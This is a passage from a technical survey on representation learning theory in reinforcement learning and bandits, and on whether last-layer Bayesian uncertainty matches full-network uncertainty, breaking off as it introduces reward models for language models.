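In reinforcement learning, the learner's policy determines which inputs it sees, so the assumption of a common input distribution makes little sense even within one task. Theorems in this area instead assume a *low-rank MDP*, in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is

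P(s′ | s, a) = φ*(s, a)ᵀμ*(s′).

Both φ* and μ* are unknown functions with d outputs. For any function V of the next state, the expected value of V(s′) is φ*(s, a)ᵀθ, where θ is the sum of μ*(s′)V(s′) over all next states. A linear head on φ* can therefore predict the future reward of every policy, apart from the immediate reward, which these theorems treat as known. In a *block MDP*, a special case, each observation, such as a camera image, reveals which of a few hidden states the system is in, and φ* indicates that state and the action.

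Low rank alone does not make learning efficient if φ* is unknown. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with only two features. In each of S states, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. The features are (1, 0) for the good action and (0, 1) for the bad one. Someone who knew these features would need almost no data, but learning them requires finding the good action in every state. With a million states, 500,000 runs are not enough to ensure a good policy.

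The learner therefore needs a limited class Φ of candidate feature maps that includes φ*, and a class Υ of candidates for μ*. The number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of these classes, as in the union bound. In the two-feature example, a class with every possible assignment of good actions has 2^S maps, so the logarithm of its size is again proportional to the number of states.

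The FLAMBE algorithm alternates between fitting φ and μ to its data by maximum likelihood and planning, inside the fitted model, policies that reach parts of feature space it has not yet covered. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final model predicts transitions to within τ on average, whichever policy generates the states. The learned features then work for any reward function without further data. With k actions and runs of H steps, the number of runs is of order

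H²²k⁹d⁷ log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/τ¹⁰.

Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, reduced these powers with an algorithm called Rep-UCB. It has a narrower goal, a policy within τ of the best for one known reward function. Rewards s steps ahead count γˢ times as much as immediate ones, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The sample bound is of order

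d⁴k² log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/((1 − γ)⁵τ²).

The table compares the bounds, without constants and logarithms, for d = 20, k = 5, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1. It replaces H with 1/(1 − γ), as Uehara and colleagues do. OLIVE, an earlier method, would have to search the whole class of candidates, which is impractical for a neural network.

| Method | Computationally practical? | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | No | 2 × 10⁹ |
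| Rep-UCB | Yes, if maximum likelihood is | 4 × 10¹³ |
| FLAMBE | Yes, if maximum likelihood is | 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ |

The logarithm multiplies the Rep-UCB figure by about 10 when there are a thousand candidate models, and by about 111,000 when the candidates are all possible settings of 10,000 sixteen-bit weights. The resulting figures are upper limits, not predictions, but they are far too large to certify any real system.

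The number of actions k appears because both algorithms collect data by choosing actions at random. A policy that always takes one action matches only 1/k of this data, so its error can be k times the average. Methods with known features avoid this factor, but Agarwal and colleagues believe that methods with learned features need further assumptions to avoid it.

Rep-UCB refits φ̂ and rebuilds A after every episode, much like the original neural-linear loop. It also adds a bonus proportional to √(φ̂ᵀA⁻¹φ̂) to the reward. The proof accounts for the changing features by measuring progress in terms of the true features φ*, which are unavailable to the algorithm.

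Uehara and colleagues prove that, averaged over starting states, the model with bonuses does not underestimate any policy's total reward by more than a small amount. This is enough to find a good policy, but the bonus is not an error bar for the prediction at a given state and action, so a robot could not use this guarantee to check whether its next step is safe. They stress that the usual linear argument cannot provide such an error bar, because the learned model and the true one don't share the same features.

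### Transfer to a new decision process

Paying this price on source tasks may be worthwhile if the features then make many later tasks easier. Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study M source tasks and a target task that all share φ* but have different functions μ. They connect the tasks through a *pointwise linear span* condition, which says that for every next state s′ there are coefficients α₁(s′), …, α_M(s′) with

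μ_target(s′) = Σᵢ αᵢ(s′)μᵢ(s′).

If an action can lead from a state to s′ in the target task, the same action must therefore be able to lead from that state to s′ in at least one source task. The coefficients may depend on s′, so different source tasks can account for the target's transitions to different next states.

The constant ᾱ measures the size of these coefficients. It is the sum, over all sources, of each source's largest |αᵢ(s′)| across states. If the coefficients change between time steps, ᾱ is the largest of these sums. When the target's transition probabilities are a fixed weighted average of the sources', ᾱ is 1.

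Their algorithm, RepTransfer, has four stages:

1. In each source task, find a policy that explores all d directions of feature space. Such a policy must exist.
2. Draw a state and action from one source task with its exploratory policy, and let the simulator of another source task produce the next state. Choose a random action there, and let a source simulator produce the state after that. Repeat this for all pairs of tasks.
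3. Fit one shared feature map φ̂ to the combined data by maximum likelihood, with a separate μ̂ for each source.
4. In the target task, freeze φ̂ and run a standard algorithm for linear features, LSVI-UCB. It fits a head for each time step, working backwards from the last, and adds an exploration bonus.

Over T episodes of H steps, the regret in the target task is of order ᾱH²d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms. With the true features, the corresponding bound is H²d^(3/2)√T, so transfer increases the bound only by a factor of ᾱ. Neither k nor the size of the feature class appears in the leading term, because the samples collected in the source tasks already account for them.

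The proof first shows that some head-like function μ̃ makes φ̂ᵀμ̃ a good approximation to the target's transition probabilities. The approximation error is at most ε_TV on average over the states and actions that any policy visits. Unlike the worst-case bound ε, this bound allows large errors at states that no policy is likely to reach. It is still stronger than a bound on the average error over a test set, because it holds for every policy, including one that a planner has optimised. Earlier transfer theorems assumed that the error at each state was at most a constant times the average.

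Agarwal and colleagues then prove that the regret of LSVI-UCB is of order

dH²Tε_TV + ᾱH²d^(3/2)√T.

The first term grows with every episode, like the misspecification term in bandits. ε_TV must be about 1/√T to keep this term below the second, where T is the number of target episodes. Since ε_TV shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of source data, the amount of source data must grow in proportion to T.

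The standard proof for LSVI-UCB requires predictions that are optimistic at every state. Agarwal and colleagues' proof requires optimism only approximately and on average along the path of the best policy. Their algorithm, like Rep-UCB, therefore has a guarantee on total reward without error bars that hold at each state.

### When the target shows what the sources rarely showed

Suppose a robot uses a camera to learn its way around a building. At each step it sees, at random, either a daytime or a night-time image of its position, and its movements work the same way in all tasks. In the target task, half the images are night-time. The five source tasks all have the same, smaller share of night-time images.

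If that share is 1 percent, a particular night image is 50 times as likely in the target as in any source. The coefficients for that image must add up to 50, so ᾱ is 50 even though each source's coefficient is only a fifth of the total. The table shows how the guarantee changes for d = 10 and H = 5, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The regret bound is informative only when it is below HT, the largest possible regret. Up to constants and logarithms, this requires T > ᾱ²H²d³.

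| Night images in the sources | ᾱ | Target episodes before the bound is informative | Source data in the bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 625,000 | 125 |
| 1% | 50 | 62.5 million | 125,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 6.25 billion | 125 million |
| None | Undefined | Never | – |

The last column holds T fixed and reflects a factor of α³, where α is the largest single coefficient. Night images are rare in the source data, so the fit can be poor on them and still have a high likelihood overall. The target puts much more weight on these poor predictions. Replacing one of the five sources with a task in which half the images are taken at night brings ᾱ back to 1, because that source alone can supply the whole target.

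The bound may be too pessimistic here. A network might recognise a corridor at night after seeing it mostly by day, but the theorem does not account for such generalisation. Agarwal and colleagues argue that some dependence on the size of the coefficients seems unavoidable in the worst case, but they leave open how large that dependence must be.

### Why the theorem needs simulators

The second stage of RepTransfer mixes tasks in a way that ordinary experience cannot. Suppose a robot can be on the left or the right, and its camera image shows which. All images are red in one source task and blue in the other. A feature map could assign (1, 0) to "left" and (0, 1) to "right" in red images, and the reverse in blue ones. If μ̂ also swaps its entries for the blue task, the model predicts both tasks perfectly.

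Suppose the target task contains both colours. A red image of the left and a blue image of the right have the same features, so any policy that relies on those features must treat them the same way. More data from the separate tasks wouldn't reveal this problem, but cross-sampling does, because it starts the red simulator from a blue image and records which red image follows. The features must then be consistent across the two colours.

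Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Without simulators, every method of learning features has some source and target tasks that meet the other conditions but on which it fails with probability at least one half. When it fails, every policy that uses only the learned features and the known rewards falls at least ½ short of the best policy. The result does not cover methods that retrain the network on the target task or use its raw images.

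The simulators also have to be unusually flexible, since a simulator of red rooms must be able to start from a blue image. No simulators are needed if the exploratory policies in every source task reach every raw observation with at least some minimum probability, but the night-time images would then have to appear in all five sources. Agarwal and colleagues consider this assumption generally too strong in practice, because the minimum probability shrinks as the number of possible observations grows.

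The experiments use a combination lock, in which an agent must choose the right action at each of 25 steps to earn a reward, and sees only high-dimensional observations of the lock's hidden state. The features come from five source tasks. The table gives the number of target-task episodes until the agent reliably opened the lock, averaged over five random seeds.

| Features used in the target | All tasks share the same observations | Each source has its own observations |
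|---|---|---|
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| RepTransfer with simulators | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| RepTransfer without simulators | 8,006 | Never |
| Best single source task | Never | Never |
| No transfer (learns from scratch) | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Transfer with simulators took 6 to 11 percent more episodes than learning with the true features. It took about one twenty-third as many episodes as learning from scratch in the first setting and one eleventh as many in the second. The figure of 181,450 has a standard deviation of about 148,000, so the larger reduction is uncertain. The counts leave out the data from the source tasks. Features from a single source failed because two hidden states can behave identically in one task but differently in another, and training on the first task may merge them.

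The second column shows that the problem in the lower bound can occur with a real network. But the target was easy in another respect, because ᾱ was 1 in both settings. In the first, the target copied one source's transitions at each step, and in the second it was a mixture of all the sources. The experiments do not test a target that mostly shows rare observations.

### Transfer from recorded data

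A hospital cannot try treatments on patients just to explore, so both the source and the target data may be fixed records. *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (Bose, Du and Fazel, 2024) keeps the linear span condition but drops the requirement that every source has explored everything. It also bounds the learned model's error at each state and action, which Rep-UCB could not do.

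The method looks at how many source observations lie near the point (s, a). Suppose a share D of one source's data has features within a distance ν of those of (s, a). The squared error of the model at (s, a) is then at most 2dν plus 1/D times the average squared error on that source's data. The first term allows for differences between neighbours. The second is small when there are many neighbours, because the model cannot be badly wrong at all of them and still fit well on average. A larger ν raises the first term and lowers the second, and the algorithm picks the best balance across all sources.

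Two inputs may be close together under one feature map and far apart under another, and the true map is unknown. The share D is therefore the smallest value over all maps in the class Φ. This minimum is hard to compute for a neural network. A flexible network could also separate almost any input from its neighbours, which would make the bound uninformative.

In the target task, the algorithm fits a head to the recorded data and subtracts a penalty from its predictions, so that it avoids actions it knows little about. Let ε(s, a) be the square root of the bound on the squared error at (s, a), now for the target and with an extra factor for the span coefficients. Let ε̄ be its root mean square over the n target observations. The penalty is H times

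(β + ε̄)√(φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂) + ε(s, a),

where Λ is A/n and β accounts for ordinary sampling error. This is the widened ellipsoid for misspecified features again, including the further ε for the prediction itself. But an error that varies from input to input replaces the unknown maximum, and the algorithm can in principle calculate it from the source data.

The final policy's shortfall depends on how well the source data cover the path of the best target policy, how well they cover the recorded target data, and how well the target data cover that same path. Even when all sources are well explored, the stated bound shrinks only as N^(−1/(4d)), where N is the number of source trajectories. Halving the bound takes about a million times as much source data for d = 5, and about 10²⁴ times as much for d = 20. More target data cannot replace good features, and Bose and colleagues note that a learner who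 works only from recorded data is left with an irreducible error from the features.

They tested the penalty on a combination lock with five steps, five actions and five source tasks. The table shows the average reward over 50 runs with 150 recorded target trajectories, where 1 is the best possible. The last column is for an algorithm that could collect its own target data, using exploration bonuses computed as if the learned features were correct.

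| Trajectories per source | No penalty | Penalty for the head only | Penalty for head and features | Exploration with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.396 | 0.736 | 1.0 | 0.049 after 50,000 episodes |
| 1,000 | 0.724 | 0.760 | 1.0 | 0.072 after 50,000 episodes |
| 1,500 | 0.764 | 0.768 | 1.0 | 1.0 after 572 episodes |

Exploration solved the task in a few hundred episodes when the features were good. It was still failing after 50,000 episodes when they were poor, while the offline method that allowed for feature errors succeeded with 150 trajectories.

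### Bandits on top of pretrained models

A pretrained model can also predict information that a bandit does not observe. Yan, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Learning with Incomplete Context*, give the example of a health app that records a person's steps but not their stress level. If past studies recorded both, a model trained on those studies can predict the stress level. The bandit then uses the expected feature vector under this prediction and fits a head with the confidence ellipsoid from 2011.

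The algorithm, PULSE-UCB, has to widen the ellipsoid because the predicted features are wrong. It adds 3d² times the sum of Dₜ over past rounds to the squared radius, where Dₜ is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the full context. If √Dₜ is about δ₀ in each round, regret is of order d√T + d^(3/2)δ₀T. The second term again grows with every round, and it disappears only if the pretrained model is perfect.

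This bound cannot hold against a rival who sees the full context, which is how Yan and colleagues state it. Suppose a coin toss that only the rival sees decides which of two advertisements earns a reward of 1. A perfect model predicts even odds, so Dₜ is zero, yet the bandit averages ½ per round and the rival earns 1. The bound is plausible only against a rival who makes the best choice possible from the visible part of the context.

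The amount of past data needed depends on how complicated the missing part is. If it is an unknown function of the d_S visible features that changes at a limited rate, δ₀ falls as N^(−1/(2+d_S)) with N past records. For the second term to grow only as √T over 15,000 rounds, N must be about 225 million for two visible features and 10²⁵ for ten, ignoring constants and the dependence on d. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same dependence on N, so a better algorithm would still need most of this data. If the relationship is linear, δ₀ falls as 1/√N, so far fewer records are needed.

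Setting the radius also requires knowing Dₜ. The past studies help because they include the information that the bandit will lack, so they can at least be used to measure how well the model predicts that information on average. This works only if the new users resemble the old ones. In a test on 186,730 advertising records from the shopping site Taobao, Yan and colleagues hid half of the 32 features and trained the prediction model on a fifth of the records. The bandit earned almost as much as one that saw all 32 features. However, the training records came from the same dataset, so the test involved no change of task.

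When several pretrained models are available, the best features may differ from one input to the next. In *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026) study a search engine that sends each query to one of M embedding models, which represent queries and products as vectors and recommend products whose vectors match. The engine receives only the chosen model's recommendation and a noisy reward. Under their assumptions, each model's expected reward is approximately a quadratic function qᵀWq of the query's vector q, plus a term common to all models. They therefore choose model m with probability proportional to exp(qᵀW_m q).

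One experiment compared kinds of routing rules on 97,345 difficult product queries from Amazon, using eight embedding models. The figures give the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the best rule of each kind loses compared with sending each query to the best model for that query.

| Routing rule | All queries | Queries with negations |
|---|---|---|
| The same model for every query | 0.035 | 0.134 |
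| Scores linear in q | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Scores quadratic in q | 0.011 | 0.011 |

No single set of pretrained features was best for all queries, but a good router lost little performance. The quadratic rule has about 2.4 million adjustable weights for 768-number vectors, so part of its advantage may come from fitting these particular queries. The comparison also uses the best rule of each kind, not one that an algorithm learned from rewards.

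For learning, Dai and colleagues prove a bound of order s√(MT), up to logarithms, on a linearised version of regret, which replaces the actual loss with its slope at the current rule. Here s is the largest dimension that any of the embedding models uses internally, and the bound does not depend on the 768 dimensions of the query vector. Bounding the reward actually lost remains an open problem, and the method produces no confidence set for the quality of any model's recommendations.

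## Does last-layer uncertainty match full-network uncertainty in experiments?

A posterior over the head treats the features as known, even though training from a different random start or on a different sample of data would have produced different ones. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue that last-layer methods understate uncertainty because they ignore uncertainty about the earlier layers. But in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, presented at the same conference, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues found that including the earlier layers makes no practical difference.

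Both papers compute Bayesian posteriors and judge them by test scores. They disagree about which uncertainty estimate is better, and neither proves coverage.

### Two ways to fit a last-layer posterior

The *Laplace approximation* puts a Gaussian around the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. For a classifier with two classes, let s be the logistic function, which turns the head's output θᵀφ(x), called the *logit*, into a probability. The last-layer version then has four steps:

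1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, with a penalty on large weights, and freeze it.
2. Compute H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + I/σ₀², where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i and σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight in the head. H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the head.
3. Invert H to get the covariance matrix V.
4. For a new input, compute the logit m = θ̂ᵀφ(x) and its variance v = φ(x)ᵀVφ(x), and report the probability s(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

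A logit of 4 gives a probability of 98 percent if its variance is ignored. The probability falls to 86 percent with a variance of 10 and to 65 percent with a variance of 100. The logit's sign does not change, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

For regression with Gaussian noise, the same steps give V = σ²A⁻¹, the posterior from ridge regression. In classification, each example counts in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent but 0.01 at 99 percent. A network whose predicted probabilities on its training examples are close to 0 or 1 therefore gets wider error bars, which depend more on the user's choice of σ₀².

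Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn the posterior during training instead. The last layer stores a mean w̄ and a covariance matrix S for the head. In regression, training minimises

Σ [(yᵢ − w̄ᵀφ(xᵢ))² + φ(xᵢ)ᵀSφ(xᵢ)]/(2σ²) + D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to this Gaussian. The sum is the average squared error of heads drawn from the Gaussian, divided by 2σ². Because this average has a closed form, training needs no random draws. One pass through the network gives the prediction w̄ᵀφ(x) with variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) + σ², and the added cost grows only with the square of d.

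If the features were frozen, the best S would again be σ²A⁻¹. Normally the features are trained together with w̄ and S on the same outcomes, so the proof for the ellipsoid doesn't apply.

For classification, the library *probly* (2026) gives each class its own mean and covariance for its weights. It draws 100 sets of logits for each input and converts them to probabilities. It uses full covariance matrices for CIFAR-10 but only their diagonals for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 2,048 features, full matrices for 1,000 classes would have 2.1 billion free entries, compared with 2 million on the diagonals. A diagonal covariance ignores correlations between weights, so it cannot represent cases where the data determine a combination of weights well but not each weight alone.

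### The 2020 argument for one Bayesian layer

A classifier with ReLU units becomes more and more certain as an input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence towards 100 percent. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the last layer alone can prevent this when there are two classes. The logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the features, so their ratio levels off. The confidence then tends to a limit of at most

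s(‖θ̂‖/√(πλmin(V)/8)),

where λmin(V) is the smallest eigenvalue of V.

This limit may still be very close to 100 percent. For a head of length 2, the formula gives 96 percent when λmin(V) is 1, but is indistinguishable from 100 percent when λmin(V) is 0.01. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that the data determine best, so more data weaken the bound.

Kristiadi and colleagues also compared the last-layer method with two Laplace approximations for all layers. The table shows how well confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

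| Training images and unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Digits, noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.537 | 0.973 |

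On real images, all four methods scored about the same. On noise, the last-layer method was perfect for the CIFAR-10 network but failed for the digit network, which gave the noise an average confidence of 99.9 percent. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only two classes. The noise test was also favourable, since Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen σ₀² to make the model uncertain about random noise.

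The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier layers, because both all-layer methods discard most of the correlations between weights. The last-layer method was much faster, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 100 and 151 seconds for the all-layer methods.

### Comparing the two kernels

Wilson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by treating the last layer and the whole network in the same way. They replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its weights ŵ:

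f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient for the head is simply φ(x). Call the gradient for all earlier weights h(x). If only the head can vary, the covariance between the values at two inputs is proportional to φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), called the *conjugate kernel*. If all weights can vary, it is proportional to φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + h(x)ᵀh(x′), which is the neural tangent kernel.

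With the same prior variance for every weight, the full network's predictive variance is never smaller than the last layer's. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues are therefore right that the last layer gives less uncertainty. But a user can raise the last layer's uncertainty by choosing a wider prior for its weights. Including the earlier layers is worth the extra computation only if it improves estimates of *where* the model is uncertain.

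In their theory, Wilson and colleagues compare two kernels of randomly initialised networks as the number of data points and the widths of all layers grow in proportion. They score each kernel by its negative log marginal likelihood per data point, so lower is better. Both kernels approach the lowest possible score, 1.42, when the network's width is much larger than the number of data points, provided the assumed noise variance τ is below 1 and the prior has the right scale.

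The last layer does worse in one regime, when the data points far outnumber the features. The full kernel can still approach 1.42 there, but the last layer's score tends to

½(1/τ + log τ + log 2π),

which is 48.6 for τ = 0.01. This regime is common in practice. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features and trains on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, about 625 per feature.

However, the theorem's outcomes are noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. The formula gives the score of a pure-noise model with an assumed variance of τ. At the correct value, τ = 1, the score is 1.42. The last layer does worse in this regime, where τ is close to zero, because a small head cannot fit millions of random outcomes, while a full network has enough gradients to do so.

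Wilson and colleagues argue that the last layer's disadvantage comes from random initialisation, because its score (lower is better) fell below the full network's during training on synthetic data, images and standard regression datasets. This is weak evidence that the last layer is better, because after training they use the network's own predictions as the prior mean. The network has already fitted these outcomes, so the part of the score that measures fit almost vanishes. That leaves the log-determinant, which is always lower for the last layer if the other settings are equal, because its kernel allows less variation. The same term rewarded overconfident features in deep kernel learning.

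### Regression, images and GPT-2

Wilson and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. To measure uncertainty, they add random noise to the trained weights and then fit the linear approximation by gradient descent, to the outcomes in regression and to the trained network's own outputs in classification. They repeat this several times and measure how much the predictions differ. Fitting removes the noise in directions that the data determine and leaves it in the others.

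This procedure assumes that the observations contain no noise. Under this assumption, if there are more data points than features and no feature is an exact combination of others, a complete fit would remove all the variation from the head. Wilson and colleagues found that many directions in feature space hardly occur in the training data. Gradient descent makes almost no progress along these directions before it stops, so some variation remains. The last-layer error bars therefore depend partly on how long the fitting runs.

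The last layer had a better average log-likelihood than the full network on seven of nine regression datasets, although most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Wilson and colleagues used validation data to adjust the scale of each method's error bars before scoring. The results therefore show that the two methods distribute uncertainty over inputs about equally well, but not that the last layer gives enough uncertainty without this adjustment. In a separate one-dimensional example, they used a scale factor of √200 for the full network and √2,000 for the last layer.

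The image experiments tested whether the variance of the predicted probability was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and higher for unfamiliar images than for correctly classified familiar ones. They included a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The table gives the results for five of the eight combinations of network and dataset, and 0.5 is again chance level.

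| Network and training images | Wrong answers: full | Wrong answers: last layer | Wrong answers: ensemble | Unfamiliar: full | Unfamiliar: last layer | Unfamiliar: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, clothing | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
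| ResNet-50, house numbers | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | – | 0.796 | 0.773 | – |

Wilson and colleagues scored all eight combinations with two measures of uncertainty and concluded that neither the full network nor the last layer is consistently better. That is true overall, but the full network did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons for unfamiliar images, where uncertainty about the features should matter most. For wrong answers, it did better in only 6 of 16. Its average advantage on unfamiliar images was just 1 to 2 percent, and the comparisons are not independent.

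Last-layer uncertainty took less time and memory to compute than full-network uncertainty. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the last layer took 34 seconds and 10.5 gigabytes of memory, and the full network took 7.6 minutes and 22 gigabytes. The ensemble took almost 48 hours.

The language experiment used GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights, which Wilson and colleagues trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Over five runs, the score for detecting wrong answers was 0.823 for the last layer (standard deviation 0.025) and 0.842 for the full network (standard deviation 0.015). This difference is not statistically significant, but the full network's true advantage could be as large as 0.05. The last layer needed 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the full network. The experiment didn't test unfamiliar kinds of text.

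### A wider prior on the same features

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues aim for the full network's uncertainty at the last layer's cost. Using the training inputs, they find the matrix M for which Mφ(x) best approximates the gradient h(x) for the earlier layers. Replacing h(x) with this approximation gives the predictive variance

φ(x)ᵀ(Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ² + (I + MᵀM)⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x).

The standard last-layer model, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, uses I where the new formula uses (I + MᵀM)⁻¹. The new variance is provably never smaller than the standard one. But the new formula still describes an ordinary last-layer model, with a prior that is wider, and by more in some directions than in others.

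Suppose MᵀM raises the prior variance in one direction of feature space from 1 to 10, and σ = 0.1. Before any data, the error in that direction has a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 1. After a single observation with a feature vector of length 1 in that direction, the standard deviation is about 0.10 with or without the correction. The correction therefore matters only in directions with very little data.

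The approximation also discards any part of h(x) that is not a linear function of φ(x). That part could distinguish two inputs with the same features, so the full gradient could sometimes detect feature collapse, which the approximation cannot.

The new method clearly improved on the standard last layer. The table shows regret on the wheel problem at two radii of the inner circle, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

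| Test | Standard last layer | With the correction | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, concrete strength (lower is better) | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Negative log-likelihood, energy use (lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Regret on the wheel, radius 0.95 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Regret on the wheel, radius 0.99 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Telling white wine from red (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

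The variational method of Harrison, Willes and Snoek, in the last column, also models uncertainty only in the head, yet it comes close to the corrected method on every row. Its features train differently, and its wheel results come from the 2024 paper instead of new runs. Even so, a last-layer method can evidently avoid most of the underestimation. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show the full neural tangent kernel, which their method approximates, only in a one-dimensional example. There the standard last layer was more certain than the full kernel, and the correction widened its error bars. Their benchmarks leave the full kernel out, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from uncertainty in the earlier layers and how much from a wider prior.

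The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A last layer with an unadjusted prior can give uncertainty estimates that are far too small, which hurts performance in a bandit. Once the scale of those estimates is right, including uncertainty from the earlier layers of the same network seems to add little.

### What a different network would have learned

Wilson and colleagues infer from their results that uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Their experiments cannot establish this, because the last-layer and full-network methods both start from one trained network. The full-network method lets the earlier weights vary, but only through a linear approximation around their trained values, so it doesn't represent a network that learned different features.

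Suppose every training photograph of a boat shows water and every training photograph of a car shows a road. One network may learn to recognise hulls and wheels, and another may learn to recognise water and tarmac. Both classify the training photographs perfectly, but they disagree about a boat being towed along a road. If a network has only background features, no head on them can recognise the hull, so the last-layer posterior may be confident that the boat is a car. A small change to the earlier weights may not create a hull feature either. An ensemble would show this uncertainty if its members had learned different features, but they might all have learned the background.

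The image results are consistent with this account. When Wilson and colleagues used mutual information, a measure of how much the sampled predictions disagree, the ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than both other methods in all five ResNet experiments that included it. They call the ensemble the strongest method overall, but it wasn't best in every comparison. For instance, the last layer was better at detecting wrong answers on CIFAR-100 and house numbers.

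Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review this literature in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and agree with the critics of last-layer uncertainty. They rate last-layer Laplace low for detecting unfamiliar inputs and medium for calibration, and deep ensembles high for both. They argue that ensembles do better because networks with different starting weights reach separate low-loss regions of weight space, whereas most Bayesian approximations stay in one region. They also give only medium ratings to several Bayesian methods that cover all layers, so treating more layers as uncertain isn't enough by itself to match an ensemble.

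These ratings are qualitative and combine studies with different networks and datasets. They also include an exception to the explanation, because Gillis and Trappenberg give a high rating for unfamiliar inputs to a group of single-network methods, including DUE, whose features are meant to keep different inputs apart. So a single network can do well if its features preserve the right differences. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that calibrating the individual networks shrinks the advantage of ensembles.

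### Good calibration is not coverage

A classifier is *calibrated* if, say, 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent confident about each of 800 sharp photographs and 200 blurred ones, and it gets 780 of the sharp ones and 120 of the blurred ones right. It is right about 900 of the 1,000, so it is perfectly calibrated, although its accuracy is 97.5 percent on sharp photographs and 60 percent on blurred ones.

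On a foggy day, 700 of 1,000 photographs are blurred. If the accuracy for each kind stays the same, the classifier gets only 71 percent right, but its confidence stays at 90 percent. Rescaling the confidence cannot fix this, because sharp and blurred photographs get the same confidence. A last-layer posterior helps only if blurred photographs have features that the training data barely cover. If the training data included many blurred photographs, the posterior will be narrow for them too, and it will not include the remaining error caused by inadequate features.

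When its conditions hold, the confidence set for a linear head covers all inputs at once, so it remains valid even if the photographs are foggy or an algorithm seeks out blurred ones. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour when the data change, and they recommend testing with several measures and under several kinds of change.

Some of the scores in this dispute test even less than calibration. In their regression experiments, Wilson and colleagues found an average calibration error of at most 0.012 for both methods, but they had adjusted the error bars to minimise that same error on validation data. A model with equally wide error bars everywhere can also pass such a test. The detection scores for images and GPT-2 depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so the GPT-2 scores would still be 0.823 and 0.842 if every reported variance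 were a hundred times too small.

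## Do last-layer confidence sets work for reward models of language models?

A reward model predicts how much people would like a response to a prompt. It is usually a language model whose last layer turns the prompt x and the response y into a feature vector φ(x, y), with a linear head that computes a score, θᵀφ(x, y). The training data are pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability s(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the true reward and s is the logistic function. If the reward for y is 1 point higher, the probability that people prefer it is 73 percent, and if it is 3 points higher, the probability is 95 percent.

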